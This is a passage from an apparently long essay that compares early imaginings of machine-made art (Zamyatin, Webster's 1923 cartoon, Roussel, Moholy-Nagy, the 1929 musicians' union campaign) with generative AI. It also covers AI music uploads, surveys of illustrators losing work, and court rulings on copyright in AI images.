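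Public opinion has also gone the other way. Ipsos repeated its survey in 2026, again with 9,000 people. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that four in five wanted labels on AI music, and 60 percent wanted fully AI-generated tracks kept out of the main charts. Two thirds thought AI could lead to a loss of creativity in music. Among Americans, 37 percent called AI a valuable tool for musicians, down 17 points in a year, compared with 61 percent of Brazilians. Deezer paid for the survey and markets itself as the service that labels AI music, so the questions may have encouraged disapproval, but only a very slanted questionnaire could hide enthusiasm like that of Zamyatin's audience in auditorium 112.

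Zamyatin was right about how such audiences form. The lecturer tells his listeners that inspired music is a disease before I-330 has played a note, and they hear what he has told them to hear. D-503's physical reaction to the music contradicts his opinions. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 52 percent of listeners felt uncomfortable at being unable to tell AI music from human music, a milder version of this experience with human and machine music reversed. But Zamyatin's public despises human music rather than machine music, so his prediction of the social reaction is a miss. Labor is also a miss, because the lecturer never mentions what became of the composers, a subject that American musicians would make unavoidable by 1929.

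### Ninety thousand tracks a day

*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. Thirteen months earlier the number was 30,000, according to TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI created uploads* (2026). Yet these tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of plays on the service, and Deezer found that up to 85 percent of those plays in 2025 were fraudulent. Usually, somebody uploads many tracks and has software play them repeatedly to collect royalties. If that rate of fraud still holds, real listening to AI music could be as low as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all plays. Zamyatin imagined machines that compose music, but he didn't anticipate that software would also be used to play it.

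A flood of music that hardly anyone plays may not count as the future Zamyatin described. But the figures are low partly because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that in July the company also announced it would delete tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for months. Listening to AI tracks is also growing, from about 0.5 percent of plays in November 2025.

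Deezer also receives only a small share of the AI music people make. Even if every AI track it receives came from Suno, that would be little more than 1 percent of Suno's reported output. Most of the other songs may be heard only by the person who typed the prompt, and Suno has more than 2 million paying subscribers. This private use is fairly close to the lecturer's promise that anyone can produce sonatas. It is much less like the end of the lecture, where a hall full of people listens to machine music together and D-503 finds it magnificent, because AI music has not yet found an admiring public.

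Some people may be listening to AI-generated music without knowing it. Of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 percent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the Ipsos survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none.

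## Webster's cartoon of automatic cartooning, 1923

In 1923, two years after Zamyatin finished *We*, the American cartoonist H. T. Webster drew a cartoon for the *New York World* about an artist who is delighted that a machine has taken over his whole job. The caption sets the scene in 2023, when electricity does all the work. An "idea dynamo" feeds a "cartoon dynamo", which does the drawing. According to Boing Boing, a blog that reproduced the picture in 2023, stacks of thousands of finished cartoons fill the room. The cartoonist stands behind the machine, telephoning his friend Frank Casey to invite him on a salmon fishing trip to Labrador, leaving that afternoon.

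Casey was a real person, the art editor of the humour magazine *Life*. In the preface to *The Best of H. T. Webster* (1953), a memorial collection, the playwright Robert Sherwood, who edited the magazine in the 1920s, recalls that Casey brought Webster to the office around 1925 to ask for a Christmas drawing. Webster said he didn't have an idea in his head, but he came back the next day with a very good one, in which an editor stuck at work on Christmas Day orders a sob story about people stuck at work on Christmas Day. In 1927 Webster drew himself trying to think of something funny about poker after losing at it the night before. American Heritage's *Webster's Unalloyed* (2025) notes that he made many cartoons about the difficulties of being a cartoonist. The dynamo drawing belongs with them, and its machine even seems to be drawing "How to Torture Your Wife", the title of one of Webster's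 own series.

A dynamo turns motion into electric current. Edison's first commercial power station opened in New York in 1882 with six 27-ton dynamos, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. About 35 percent of Americans had electricity at home in 1920, and nearly 70 percent did by the end of the decade, according to Gizmodo's *The Cartoonist of the Future’s Dynamo Drawing Machines* (2014). Power companies advertised electricity as a worker. The Library of Congress' *Featured Advertisement* (2013) reproduces a notice that New York Edison placed in the *New-York Tribune* in October 1920, when Webster was drawing for that paper. The notice has caricatures of a man in a wig doing various jobs with electric help, including one at a printing press. Webster extended the idea from printing a newspaper to thinking up its contents.

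### Two dynamos and two models

Webster's arrangement closely resembles one that OpenAI introduced in October of 2023, the year in his caption, when it connected its image generator DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT. A user could ask for a cartoon about, say, electricity. The language model then wrote a detailed description of who stands where and what they are doing, and the image model drew it.

Modern readers read some of this likeness into the cartoon. Webster had no theory of computing. He split the machine in two because a cartoonist's work has two parts, thinking of a joke and drawing it. The labels name the dynamos without explaining how either works, and no earlier cartoons go into them, whereas both of OpenAI's models had to be trained on an enormous amount of human work. Nobody gives the machine a prompt either, since the only person in the room is talking about salmon. Software engineers have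 also moved away from the division, and in March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a single model that handles both words and pictures.

In early 2023 most people who used an image generator came up with the ideas themselves, which was the job of the "idea dynamo" in Webster's cartoon. Boing Boing's writer, for example, asked Midjourney for a scan of an old newspaper cartoon about a cartoonist who relaxes while a mechanical contraption draws for him. The writer supplied the situation, the character, the period and the joke, and the program only drew them. A closer match to Webster's machine is an AI agent of 2026, which a person could instruct once to invent, draw and post a cartoon every morning.

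Webster therefore foresaw the capability, a machine that produces both the joke and the drawing in far larger numbers than anyone needs. A thousand cartoons, printed one a day, would last a newspaper almost three years. He only partly foresaw the form the technology would take. One person can run his machine with no effort, but it appears to be a private piece of heavy equipment, while today's companies rent their models to anyone, including the cartoonist's editor. He did not predict the social reaction, since the drawing shows no readers.

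### Whether ideas were the harder half

The Gizmodo article took the cartoon as a spoof but still considered whether it might come true. It claimed that versions of the cartoon dynamo already existed in 2014, but called the idea dynamo "the hardest nut to crack for creative endeavors" and did not expect cartoonists to be leaving for Labrador any time soon. It concluded that no one could officially call the prediction a failure for another nine years, and added that outlandish predictions sometimes come true.

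This underestimated how hard the drawing would be. In 2014 computers could print, trace and colour pictures, but no program could draw whatever scene a person described. Programs that could do so arrived in the early 2020s, at about the same time as programs that could suggest a joke in fluent English. In 2022 Jason Allen won an art contest with a Midjourney image. WIRED's *Why does AI art look like a 70s prog rock album cover* (2023) takes its title from a newspaper reader's comment on the winning picture. The comment is unkind, but it fits many AI images of that period, which rendered second-hand ideas skilfully.

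Tests of humour measure the idea half more carefully. Most of them use the *New Yorker* magazine's weekly contest, in which readers send in captions for a cartoon that has none and a crowd rates the entries. In the easier kind of test, a model has to pick the funnier of two captions. *Anamnesis* (2026), a paper on simulating survey respondents, gives an example in which the choices are "It comes with sub-par schools but a world-class trauma center" and "If we time it right, I can get you in this house today", and the second is correct. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, got about 70 percent of such pairs right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Researchers therefore made a harder version for *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), in which the model has to find a top-ten caption among others that ranked between 1,000th and 1,009th.

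*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) gave a model some extra training and tested it on two pairs of captions from each of 50 contests. One pair set the winner against the caption in 1,000th place, and the other set 30th place against 300th. Five well-known experts judged the same pairs, and the model did only slightly worse than the best of them, Bob Mankoff, the *New Yorker*'s former cartoon editor and the creator of the contest. Choosing a joke is much easier than writing one, but a program that chooses well could generate a hundred captions and keep the best.

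In *AI Humor Generation* (2025), 32 people rated picture captions on a five-point scale. Captions from a system the researchers had designed for humour averaged 2.27, compared with about 2.06 for GPT-4o with a specially engineered prompt and 2.35 for the top captions by Instagram users. The raters didn't find any of the three sets very funny. The researchers called their system competitive with the Instagram users because the difference between the two just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but with so few raters, that is weak evidence of equality.

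A year later the best method in *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) averaged 3.51 out of 5 on one set of cartoons and 3.38 on another, where 3 meant moderately funny and 4 meant funny. These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier 2.27 because the pictures and judges were different. Only twelve people rated the captions, and they compared them with captions from six other AI methods, not with human jokes.

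All of these tests also begin with a finished cartoon. Webster's idea dynamo has to produce the situation as well, and a new one every day for readers who remember yesterday's. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are old models as of December 2026, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 2,000 creative professionals and independent creators in the United States, Britain and Japan, found that they used AI for brainstorming more than for any other task. Adobe sells AI tools and has an interest in this result. In the company's interviews for *The Future of Creative Work*, however, some professionals said they check their own ideas against a model's output and start again if the model has produced the same idea.

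The 2014 article was right that good ideas would be harder to automate than good drawing, but wrong that this would keep the machine from arriving. A model can supply endless passable ideas, which is enough for many of the jobs illustrators used to get. Ideas that other people's models won't also suggest are scarce. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, the art director Amber Day reports that clients now care more about message and voice than drawing style, because styles have become so easy to copy.

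### The year 2023

Webster's choice of 2023 is the main reason the cartoon became famous a second time. Boing Boing reported that it was spreading on social media because it "uncannily predicts the rise of generative AI in 2023". The date looks almost exact, since the public got image generators in 2022 and ChatGPT at the end of that year.

Webster presumably got the year 2023 by adding a hundred years to the date on the newspaper. He gave no reason why the machine should take a century, and the drawing would work equally well with another year in the caption. The caption is also a weaker prediction than its admirers suggest. It describes a day in 2023 but doesn't say when the machine was invented, so any year from 2022 onward would have fit. If Webster had drawn the same picture in 1940 and set it in 2040, people would already be calling him right.

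The cartoon seems prophetic partly because people picked it out in hindsight. Before image generators arrived, people treated it as a joke about cartoonists. Craig Yoe included it in his 2013 collection *Comics About Cartoonists*, and in 2014 Gizmodo was ready to count it among the failed predictions. Newspapers of the 1920s printed many pictures of life in a hundred years' time, and few people share the ones that were wrong. Even this cartoon's caption is mostly wrong, since electricity did not do all the work in 2023, but people shared it for the one job it got right.

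The coincidence of dates is therefore no evidence that Webster could predict when an invention would arrive. It does show how unreliable a confident dismissal was nine years before the deadline, when the obstacle it named was real but the methods that would overcome it had barely begun.

### What happened to illustrators

Readers in 2023 immediately disputed Webster's prediction about labor. On the forum for Boing Boing's *This 1923 cartoon predicted the 2023 advent of generative AI*, one reader objected that if the machine worked, the cartoonist would be out of a job instead of going fishing. Another replied that the cartoonist would be fine if he owned the machine and sold what it made.

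There are too few cartoonists for good statistics, but they share a market with illustrators, whose British trade association surveyed 549 of them in 2026. The fullest account is *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), in which the Beijing newspaper 新京报 summarizes The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds*. Of those who answered, 46 percent had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32 percent in 2025. More than half had earned less from illustration over the past twelve months. Thirty-one percent had faced pressure to accept lower fees, and 27 percent had to meet shorter deadlines. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, over half put the year's loss at £2,500 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more.

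The survey also found that clients had asked 36 percent of the illustrators to copy, correct or redraw a picture made by AI, a job that Webster hadn't thought of. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that comics artists had lost commissions too, and that some had taken work refining AI art. In these cases the idea comes from the client's AI, and a person does the work that Webster gave to the cartoon dynamo.

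The survey probably exaggerates the damage. The invitation, the Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, mentioned reduced fees and shorter deadlines before people answered any questions, and explained that the association wanted evidence to put before decision-makers. Anyone with a loss to report had more reason to reply. The overall figure of 46 percent also depends on the make-up of the sample. Of respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60 percent had lost work to AI, against 36 percent of the others, so about two in five respondents must have belonged to the first group. If the true share in the profession were one in five, the same rates would give an overall figure of about 41 percent. The association warned against blaming AI for everything, because a weak economy and years of shrinking budgets had also hurt illustrators.

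Losing work to AI also doesn't always mean earning less. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) describes a similar survey by Britain's Association of Photographers, which about 600 of its 3,000 members answered. Although 58 percent had lost work to generative AI, respondents' income had risen 10 percent in a year. A photographer can lose one commission and find a better one, which wouldn't show up in answers to a question about lost work.

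Prices are harder to track. An illustrator told Creative Boom that book covers paid around £450 fifteen years ago and that some clients now offer £350, before the agent's fee. That is a 22 percent fall before inflation, but it is one person's experience, and much of the fall may predate image generators. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025), which covers a worldwide survey of 1,500 illustrators, reports slowing income growth and worsening mental health. In July 2026, only 21 percent of the 380 illustrators who answered a pricing survey felt fairly paid (Cowan, 2026, *Illustrator pricing in 2026*). Illustrators complained about pay long before 2022, so judging AI's effect would require an earlier figure for comparison.

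Stronger evidence that AI itself changes artists' behaviour comes from Pixiv, a Japanese website where illustrators post their work. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compared illustrators who draw different subjects, such as Pokémon. Illustrators cut their uploads more if AI images had flooded their subject. A general recession would not explain that difference, because it would affect illustrators on the site whatever they drew. The most exposed illustrators also began to avoid tags common on AI images and to draw a wider range of subjects. The study measures uploads, though, and many people post on Pixiv without being paid.

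The evidence on whole professions conflicts. Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, reports an analysis that found 200,000 fewer American jobs in creative work and media than when ChatGPT appeared. But this comparison can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened to media companies in those four years. Makridis, in *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, instead sees creative work being reorganised, with artists trying more versions and producing more, and perhaps having to work longer hours before their pay catches up. In an article for the polling company Gallup, Makridis adds that early data show no collapse in artistic work.

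Unlike Zamyatin, Webster predicted how machines would affect artists' labor, but the leisure he imagined has not arrived so far. May (2026), in *The state of the creative industry 2026*, describes 882 creative professionals as exhausted, anxious about the future and using AI tools they don't trust. Chatfield (2026), in *Everyone's Tired & Nobody Trusts the Robot*, a New York cartoonist's response to the same survey, highlights the 69 percent who reported burnout. AI may have little to do with that burnout, but these professionals are plainly not at leisure.

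### Who keeps the saved time

Webster's cartoonist can go fishing because his income doesn't change when his work disappears. Whether a cartoonist would keep his income depends on who has the machine. Suppose a cartoon takes eight hours to make and pays $400, and a machine cuts the time to two hours. Suppose also that a cartoonist will work for $50 an hour if competition forces him to. The figures below are invented.

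| Who has the machine | Fee per cartoon | Cartoons a day | Hours of work | Day's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $400 | 1 | 8 | $400 |
| One cartoonist | $400 | 1 | 2 | $400 |
| Every cartoonist | $100 | 4 | 8 | $400 |
| The newspaper, which hires a cartoonist for corrections | $100 | 1 | 2 | $100 |

Webster's cartoon shows the second row, where the cartoonist has six free hours because his editor still pays the price of a handmade drawing. Once every cartoonist has the machine, somebody will offer the same drawing for less, and the fee will fall until it covers only two hours of work. Newspapers then get the saving as cheaper cartoons. The third row is also optimistic, since a newspaper that prints one cartoon a day doesn't need four, and some cartoonists would sell nothing. In the last row the newspaper keeps the saving directly, and the cartoonist again has six free hours but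 $300 less.

Today's image generators are cheap and open to everyone, so the last two rows describe more of the market. The British illustrators who reported lower fees and shorter deadlines are roughly in the third row, and those who redraw a client's AI picture are in the fourth. Some people are trying to stay in the second. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports a survey of 1,033 creatives by Envato, which sells design materials. It found that 58 percent used AI every day, more than half didn't tell their clients, and only one in four reported any financial benefit. One advantage of not telling clients is that they have less reason to ask for a discount if they don't know how long a job took.

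Competition has less effect on an artist whom buyers can't replace. AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection*, a commentary based on conversations with agents and artists, reports that some illustrators thrived in 2025, though it doesn't say how many, and that visible brushstrokes command a premium. Buyers couldn't replace Webster either. Many readers turned to his cartoon first after the headlines, American Heritage reports, and by the end of his life 126 daily newspapers carried his work. He could sell one drawing 126 times, which saved him more labor than drawing faster would have. He spent his winters in Florida and went salmon fishing every spring, a sport he took up some years after drawing the 1923 cartoon.

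Even so, he didn't own everything he made. Drawings from his years at the *World* carry the copyright notice of the newspaper's publishing company, and his later ones carry the *Herald Tribune*'s. Webster died on September 22, 1952, on his way home from a weekend fishing trip. The *Herald Tribune* had a stack of finished, unpublished cartoons and kept printing them until April 4, 1953.

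## Pictures made by machine or to order, 1910 to 1923

The dynamos in Webster's 1923 cartoon chose their own subjects, but the machine that the French writer Raymond Roussel imagined in 1910 could paint only the scene in front of it. Also in 1923, a German factory made three pictures to the exact instructions of the Hungarian artist László Moholy-Nagy. An image generator produces a finished picture without a person painting it, like Roussel's machine, and works to order, like the factory.

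### Louise Montalescot's painting machine

Roussel paid to publish his novel *Impressions d'Afrique*. It is set at the court of an imaginary African emperor, Talou VII, where shipwrecked Europeans put on a gala while they wait to be ransomed. The next morning Louise Montalescot, who has worked all night in a hut full of flasks, leads everyone to the edge of the emperor's garden to see her invention.

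Louise sets up a smooth brown plate, extremely sensitive to light, on a tripod like a camera's. Very fine wires run from every part of its back and carry what the plate registers through a box of batteries to a second plate, inside a metal sphere more than a metre around. A narrow metal wheel passes over this second plate slice by slice, and the current drives rods, pistons and cylinders that move a jointed arm. The arm ends in about ten brushes arranged like the spokes of a wheel. She has already laid out the colours in separate heaps on a palette.

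When Louise takes the lid off the brown plate, the arm dips a brush in blue mixed with a little white and paints a thin vertical strip of sky at the top left of the canvas. Another brush mixes a golden yellow and continues the strip downwards. The machine works across the canvas in this way until it reaches the right edge, and Louise stops the arm by putting the lid back on. The painting matches the garden exactly, including one last star. She then replaces a brush with a pencil and asks fifteen or twenty onlookers to pose as people in a busy street and keep still. The machine draws them in a few minutes, and they all recognise themselves.

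This is a colour camera connected to a printer that uses brushes. The Lumière brothers had sold colour photographic plates since 1907, so Roussel didn't have to guess that a surface could record colour. The wires and the wheel are a better prediction of later technology, since a digital camera also measures light separately at each point of a picture and a scanner also reads a page in strips. But the machine could not have worked as described, because it has no lens. Light from the whole garden would fall on every part of the plate, which would register only a blur.

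Louise's machine needs a garden in front of it to paint one, but an image generator doesn't, because it was trained on pictures of many gardens. The generator also refines the whole picture at once, whereas her machine finishes each strip before starting the next. Her audience can compare the painting with the garden itself. Someone who asks a generator for a garden at dawn can compare the result only with the words of the request.

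Roussel based all the novel's inventions on puns, according to Hugill's guest entry on its imaginary instruments. He wasn't trying to predict anything. The chemist Bex's automatic orchestra, for example, plays different music at different temperatures because the French *degrés* can mean both the steps of a scale and the marks on a thermometer. The plot also came from wordplay. Ives (2022), in *New Impressions of the Human*, says Roussel began with a phrase about white letters on an old billiard table (*billard*), changed one letter to get an old pillager (*pillard*), and wrote the novel to get from one phrase to the other. Ives connects this interest in language that seems to make meaning by itself with machine learning. The comparison suits Roussel's method of finding ideas better than his painting machine, though he still had to write the novel himself.

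### Pictures from a sign factory

Moholy-Nagy's three pictures are abstract compositions in porcelain enamel on steel, identical except in size. Each has a black strip from top to bottom and two shapes made of lines that cross at right angles. Kac's *Aspects of the Aesthetics of Telecommunications* quotes a 1944 account in which Moholy-Nagy recalled ordering five paintings from a sign factory by telephone in 1922. He had the factory's colour chart and a sketch on graph paper in front of him. The supervisor had paper with the same squares and filled in the shapes as Moholy-Nagy dictated them, "like playing chess by correspondence". He wanted several sizes to study how enlargement and reduction changed the relations between the colours.

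His first wife, Lucia Moholy, who was living with him at the time, disputed this story in a 1972 book. She said he ordered the pictures in person and was so pleased when they arrived that he exclaimed, "I might even have done it over the phone!" His second wife, Sibyl Moholy-Nagy, wrote that he dictated the pictures to the factory's foreman, but she married him years later and presumably heard the story from him. Kac thinks the artist's own account should prevail unless somebody disproves it.

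Lucia Moholy's version seems more likely. MoMA's *László Moholy-Nagy. EM 2 (Telephone Picture)* dates the work to 1923 and places the factory in Weimar, where Moholy-Nagy started teaching at the Bauhaus art school that year, so he probably had the date wrong as well. A statement from 1924, when the pictures were shown in Berlin, also supports her. *Rethinking Telephony From Moholy-Nagy, or RTFM* (2012) quotes its claim that anyone could have such works made from a standard colour chart and a grid, and "can therefore even order them by telephone", but the statement doesn't say that anyone had done so.

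Kac notes that the *Dada Almanac*, published in Berlin in 1920, had already proposed as a joke that painters could order pictures by telephone and have a cabinet-maker produce them. The critic Adolf Behne took the idea more seriously, imagining in 1924 that anyone might one day telephone a factory for a painting as durable as a street sign. Behne's version is closer to an image generator than Moholy-Nagy's, because the customer doesn't have to be an artist.

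### One picture specified two ways

Moholy-Nagy's order, like a prompt, separated the instruction from the work of carrying it out, but it left the factory nothing to decide. The table below specifies one simple invented picture, first as a prompt and then as an order like his. The grid is 20 squares wide and 32 high, which suits the middle-sized enamel if each square is about 1.5 centimetres wide.

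| Part | Order by grid | Prompt | What the prompt leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 20 by 32 squares, white | "A white enamel panel" | Size and proportions |
| Strip | Columns 12 and 13, all rows, black | "with a black strip from top to bottom" | Width and position |
| Square | Columns 15 to 18, rows 6 to 9, red no. 4 | "and a red square to the right of it" | Size, position and shade |

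Suppose the generator had to use the same grid. If *r* columns remain to the right of the strip, the strip can start in any of 20 − *r* columns, and there are *r*(*r* + 1)(97 − *r*)/6 ways to fit a square beside it. Multiplying these two numbers and adding the results for every *r* from 1 to 19 gives 207,746 pictures that fit the prompt. With ten reds on the colour chart, more than two million pictures fit the prompt, while only one fits the order by grid.

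An actual generator has far more freedom, since its pictures often have a million or more pixels. It might add reflections to the enamel or show the panel hanging on a gallery wall. Prompts are useful because they leave out so much detail. Ordering a picture of a person or an animal by grid would take thousands of entries, which hardly anyone would want to dictate.

People can narrow the choice by writing a longer prompt, supplying a sketch or photograph, running the same prompt many times and keeping the best result, or marking one area of a picture and asking for a change there. In Stable Diffusion they can also set the seed, a number that determines the static from which the picture starts. The same prompt, seed, model and settings will normally produce the same picture again. Together they fix every detail as firmly as Moholy-Nagy's grid did, but the user can't know those details until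 the picture appears.

Roussel partly foresaw the capability of generative AI, because his machine makes accurate pictures unaided but can't invent one. Moholy-Nagy partly foresaw its form, in which a customer sends instructions and somebody else's equipment makes the picture. Neither foresaw the social reaction or the effect on labor. Roussel's onlookers admire the machine and nobody objects. No painters lose work in his novel, and Moholy-Nagy gave a sign maker extra business.

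### Who owns a prompted picture

In January 2025 the US Copyright Office reported that people can claim copyright in what generative AI produces only where a human author has determined enough of the expressive elements (US Copyright Office, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). For example, a person's own drawing may still be visible in the output. The Office found that prompts alone don't give the user enough control, but it limited this finding to "current generally available technology" (quoted in IPWatchdog, *Part Two*, 2025).

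The Office's main example was a picture of a cat in a robe, generated from a detailed prompt. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists what the prompt had not specified: the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and expression, the clothes under its robe, and an out-of-place human hand. The Office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes the user an author, because each revision only produces more pictures to choose from. It had already applied this view to Jason Allen's prize-winning Midjourney image. Allen said he had revised his prompt at least 624 times, but in 2023 the Office refused to register the picture because he would not give up his claim to the parts Midjourney had made.

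By this reasoning, Moholy-Nagy would be the author of his enamels whether or not he ordered them by telephone, because he decided where everything went and what colour it was.

The best-known American lawsuit on the subject, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, arose when Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for copyright in "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture he said his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2025 that the author must be human. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). That leaves the appeals court's decision in place, but *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) notes that the justices could still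 take up human authorship in another case. Because Thaler credited the machine, the case does little to settle whether someone who spends a week refining a prompt can claim authorship.

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man named Li held the copyright in a portrait of a young woman he had made with Stable Diffusion. A blogger had used it to illustrate a poem without asking him. Li had written long lists of things to include and leave out, and had adjusted the settings after seeing early results. The judges treated the generator as his tool, found that these choices expressed his own taste and judgment, and awarded him 500 yuan, about $70. In 2025, however, a court in Zhangjiagang refused copyright for Midjourney images of a butterfly-shaped chair because the person who had prompted them could not show enough original choices.

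The American rule may slightly help illustrators. If nobody owns a picture made by prompting alone, a publisher can't stop a competitor from copying it. A publisher that wants exclusive rights to a book cover therefore has a reason to pay an artist to draw or substantially redraw it.

### Whether instructing is making

The art world accepted long ago that an artist can leave the handiwork to others. MoMA credits the enamels to Moholy-Nagy and describes him as a producer of concepts. In 1969 the Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago took the story that he ordered them by telephone as a precedent for *Art by Telephone*, an exhibition of works its staff made from instructions that 36 artists gave by phone. Gopnik (2016), in *Did Laszlo Moholy-Nagy Phone-In His Best Art?*, calls the telephone story a lie but values it for the idea that making art is mental rather than manual.

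This argument works well for Moholy-Nagy, whose mental work included every line. It is weaker for somebody who types "a cat in a robe". A patron who asks a painter for a portrait of his dog has also had an idea and given an instruction, but nobody calls him the painter. The American artist John Baldessari drew attention to this difference between patron and painter in 1969 by commissioning a series of paintings and putting the painters' names in the titles. LACMA on Fire's *Did Moholy-Nagy Phone In These Paintings?* (2017) reproduces one called *A Painting by Edgar Transue*.

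A picture doesn't need to have an author. Defenders of prompting can reply that crediting the user takes nothing away from an Edgar Transue, because a generator isn't a person, but that doesn't make the user the author. Someone who picks up a beautiful piece of driftwood has shown good taste without having carved it.

Photography is a harder case for the sceptics. Complete control can't be the test of authorship, because most photographs would fail it. A photographer doesn't decide the shape of each leaf or the expression of each passer-by, and may keep one picture out of five hundred. In 1884 the US Supreme Court nevertheless held that Napoleon Sarony was the author of his photograph of Oscar Wilde, because he had posed Wilde and chosen the costume, the setting and the light. Louise Montalescot would have a fair claim to authorship by that standard, because she stopped where the colours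 pleased her and waited for the best moment of the dawn, although the emperor chose where to put the easel.

A more workable test is how much of the visible picture came from the user's own decisions. Someone who writes a one-line prompt contributes very little, while someone who supplies a sketch and corrects the picture area by area may contribute most of it. The Copyright Office and the Beijing court both reason roughly this way, but they disagree about how much credit to give users for wording and settings whose effects they can't foresee.

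Art buyers still care about who physically made a work as well as the idea behind it. Gopnik observes that sophisticated collectors pay more for a Warhol they know the artist touched, even though he left much of the manual work to others.

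## The musicians' union campaign against robot music, 1929 to 1931

Between 1929 and 1931 the American Federation of Musicians spent about a million dollars asking cinema audiences to care how their music was made. Its newspaper advertisements showed a robot plucking a harp, feeding instruments into a meat grinder and nursing a baby. The union urged readers to demand live orchestras instead of "canned music", the recordings that were replacing them.

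The robot in the union's advertisements stood for a real machine, the loudspeaker, which had already put thousands of musicians out of work by the time the first advertisement appeared. We can therefore check the union's claims and trace what the musicians did next.

### From the orchestra pit to the loudspeaker

Silent films had live music, partly for the mood and partly, according to Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul*, to cover the noise of the projector. Small and rural theaters had a piano, and city theaters had an orchestra. Leiter (1953), in *The Musicians and Petrillo*, a history of the union, estimates that films had multiplied the number of theater musicians by ten before the film industry began dismissing them.

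In 1926 Warner Brothers introduced Vitaphone, which played a gramophone record in time with the film. A year later Fox demonstrated Movietone, which stored the sound on the film itself. About 2,000 American theaters had sound equipment by 1929. Existing contracts delayed the dismissal of some theater musicians. TIME's *Musicians' Plight* (1929) describes a theater in Akron, Ohio, whose musicians played for fifteen minutes a day but had to stay in the pit for three hours, or six on Sundays, because leaving would have broken their contract.

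The owners' reasons were financial. Leiter calculates that an orchestra of fifteen players at $60 a week each cost $46,800 a year. Sound equipment for a large theater cost at most $15,000, less than seventeen weeks of the orchestra's wages.

| Year | Musicians employed in American theaters | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 22,000 | Leiter |
| 1929 | Over 19,000 | Leiter |
| 1930 | Under 14,000 | Leiter |
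| 1950 | 4,085 | Leiter |

That is a fall of 81 percent in 24 years. More than half of the players who remained in 1950 worked on plays, musicals, opera or ballet. Sound film did create about 200 jobs in Hollywood studios, which paid $500 a week. Hundreds of musicians travelled to Los Angeles hoping for one of these jobs, until the union let its branch there bar newcomers from film work.

*The Birth of the Talkies* quotes government interviews with musicians who had lost their jobs. One, a pianist, had earned about $40 a week in a small theater until October 1930. He had since taken a civil-service examination as a translator, and his family sometimes didn't know where the next day's food would come from. The Depression made other work harder to find, but it doesn't explain why the theaters dismissed their orchestras. In July 1929, before the stock market crash, a Fox executive said theaters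 were doing 30 percent more business than in 1928.

### Sousa's warning of 1906

The union's arguments were older than sound film. John Philip Sousa, America's most famous bandleader and the composer of "The Stars and Stripes Forever", had used most of them against the phonograph and the player piano in *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906). He complained that machines offered a substitute for "human skill, intelligence, and soul", and he was already using the phrase "canned music".

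He mainly predicted that if families could hear music without anybody practising, children would stop learning instruments, amateur players would disappear, and their teachers would have no pupils. He also imagined mothers leaving lullabies to a phonograph, a couple in a canoe with a gramophone playing love songs, and a regiment marching to war behind an enormous phonograph on a car. He meant these as absurdities, but people now commonly play recorded lullabies and take music on camping trips.

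The evidence on amateurs is mixed. TIME reported from census figures that American production of musical instruments had fallen 38.9 percent since 1927, to $60 million a year, and blamed radio. But Leiter reports that teaching in American high schools, colleges and music schools improved so much that by 1940 the country's orchestral players were among the best in the world. Many homes did replace the piano with a machine, as Sousa had predicted, but people did not stop learning to play, as he had also predicted they would.

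He also had a financial complaint, which he gave as his immediate reason for writing the article. Manufacturers sold his marches on records and piano rolls without paying him. At a hearing in Congress, he heard one manufacturer claim a constitutional right to use any composition without payment, while expecting protection for his own patents. Composers now object to unlicensed AI training on much the same grounds, though the companies that defend it as fair use rely on a different legal argument.

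Sousa's own recordings don't affect his argument about royalties, although *John Philip Sousa and ‘The Menace of Mechanical Music’* (2009) notes that modern writers have called him a hypocrite because his band made many of them. In 1909 Congress gave composers a payment for mechanical copies, but the American Federation of Musicians' *125 Years* points out that the law left out the people who played the music. A composer could therefore earn money from every copy of a record, while a violinist got only a fee for the session.

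### The robot and its numbers

Some union branches wanted musicians to stop recording. Joseph Weber, the union's president, thought that nobody could block a technology permanently and that film studios would hire the best players away from the union. He appealed to the public instead.

The union's first advertisement appeared on October 21, 1929. It showed a robot playing a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. About forty more had appeared by the end of 1931. Writers give different figures for the campaign, mostly because the figures are for different dates.

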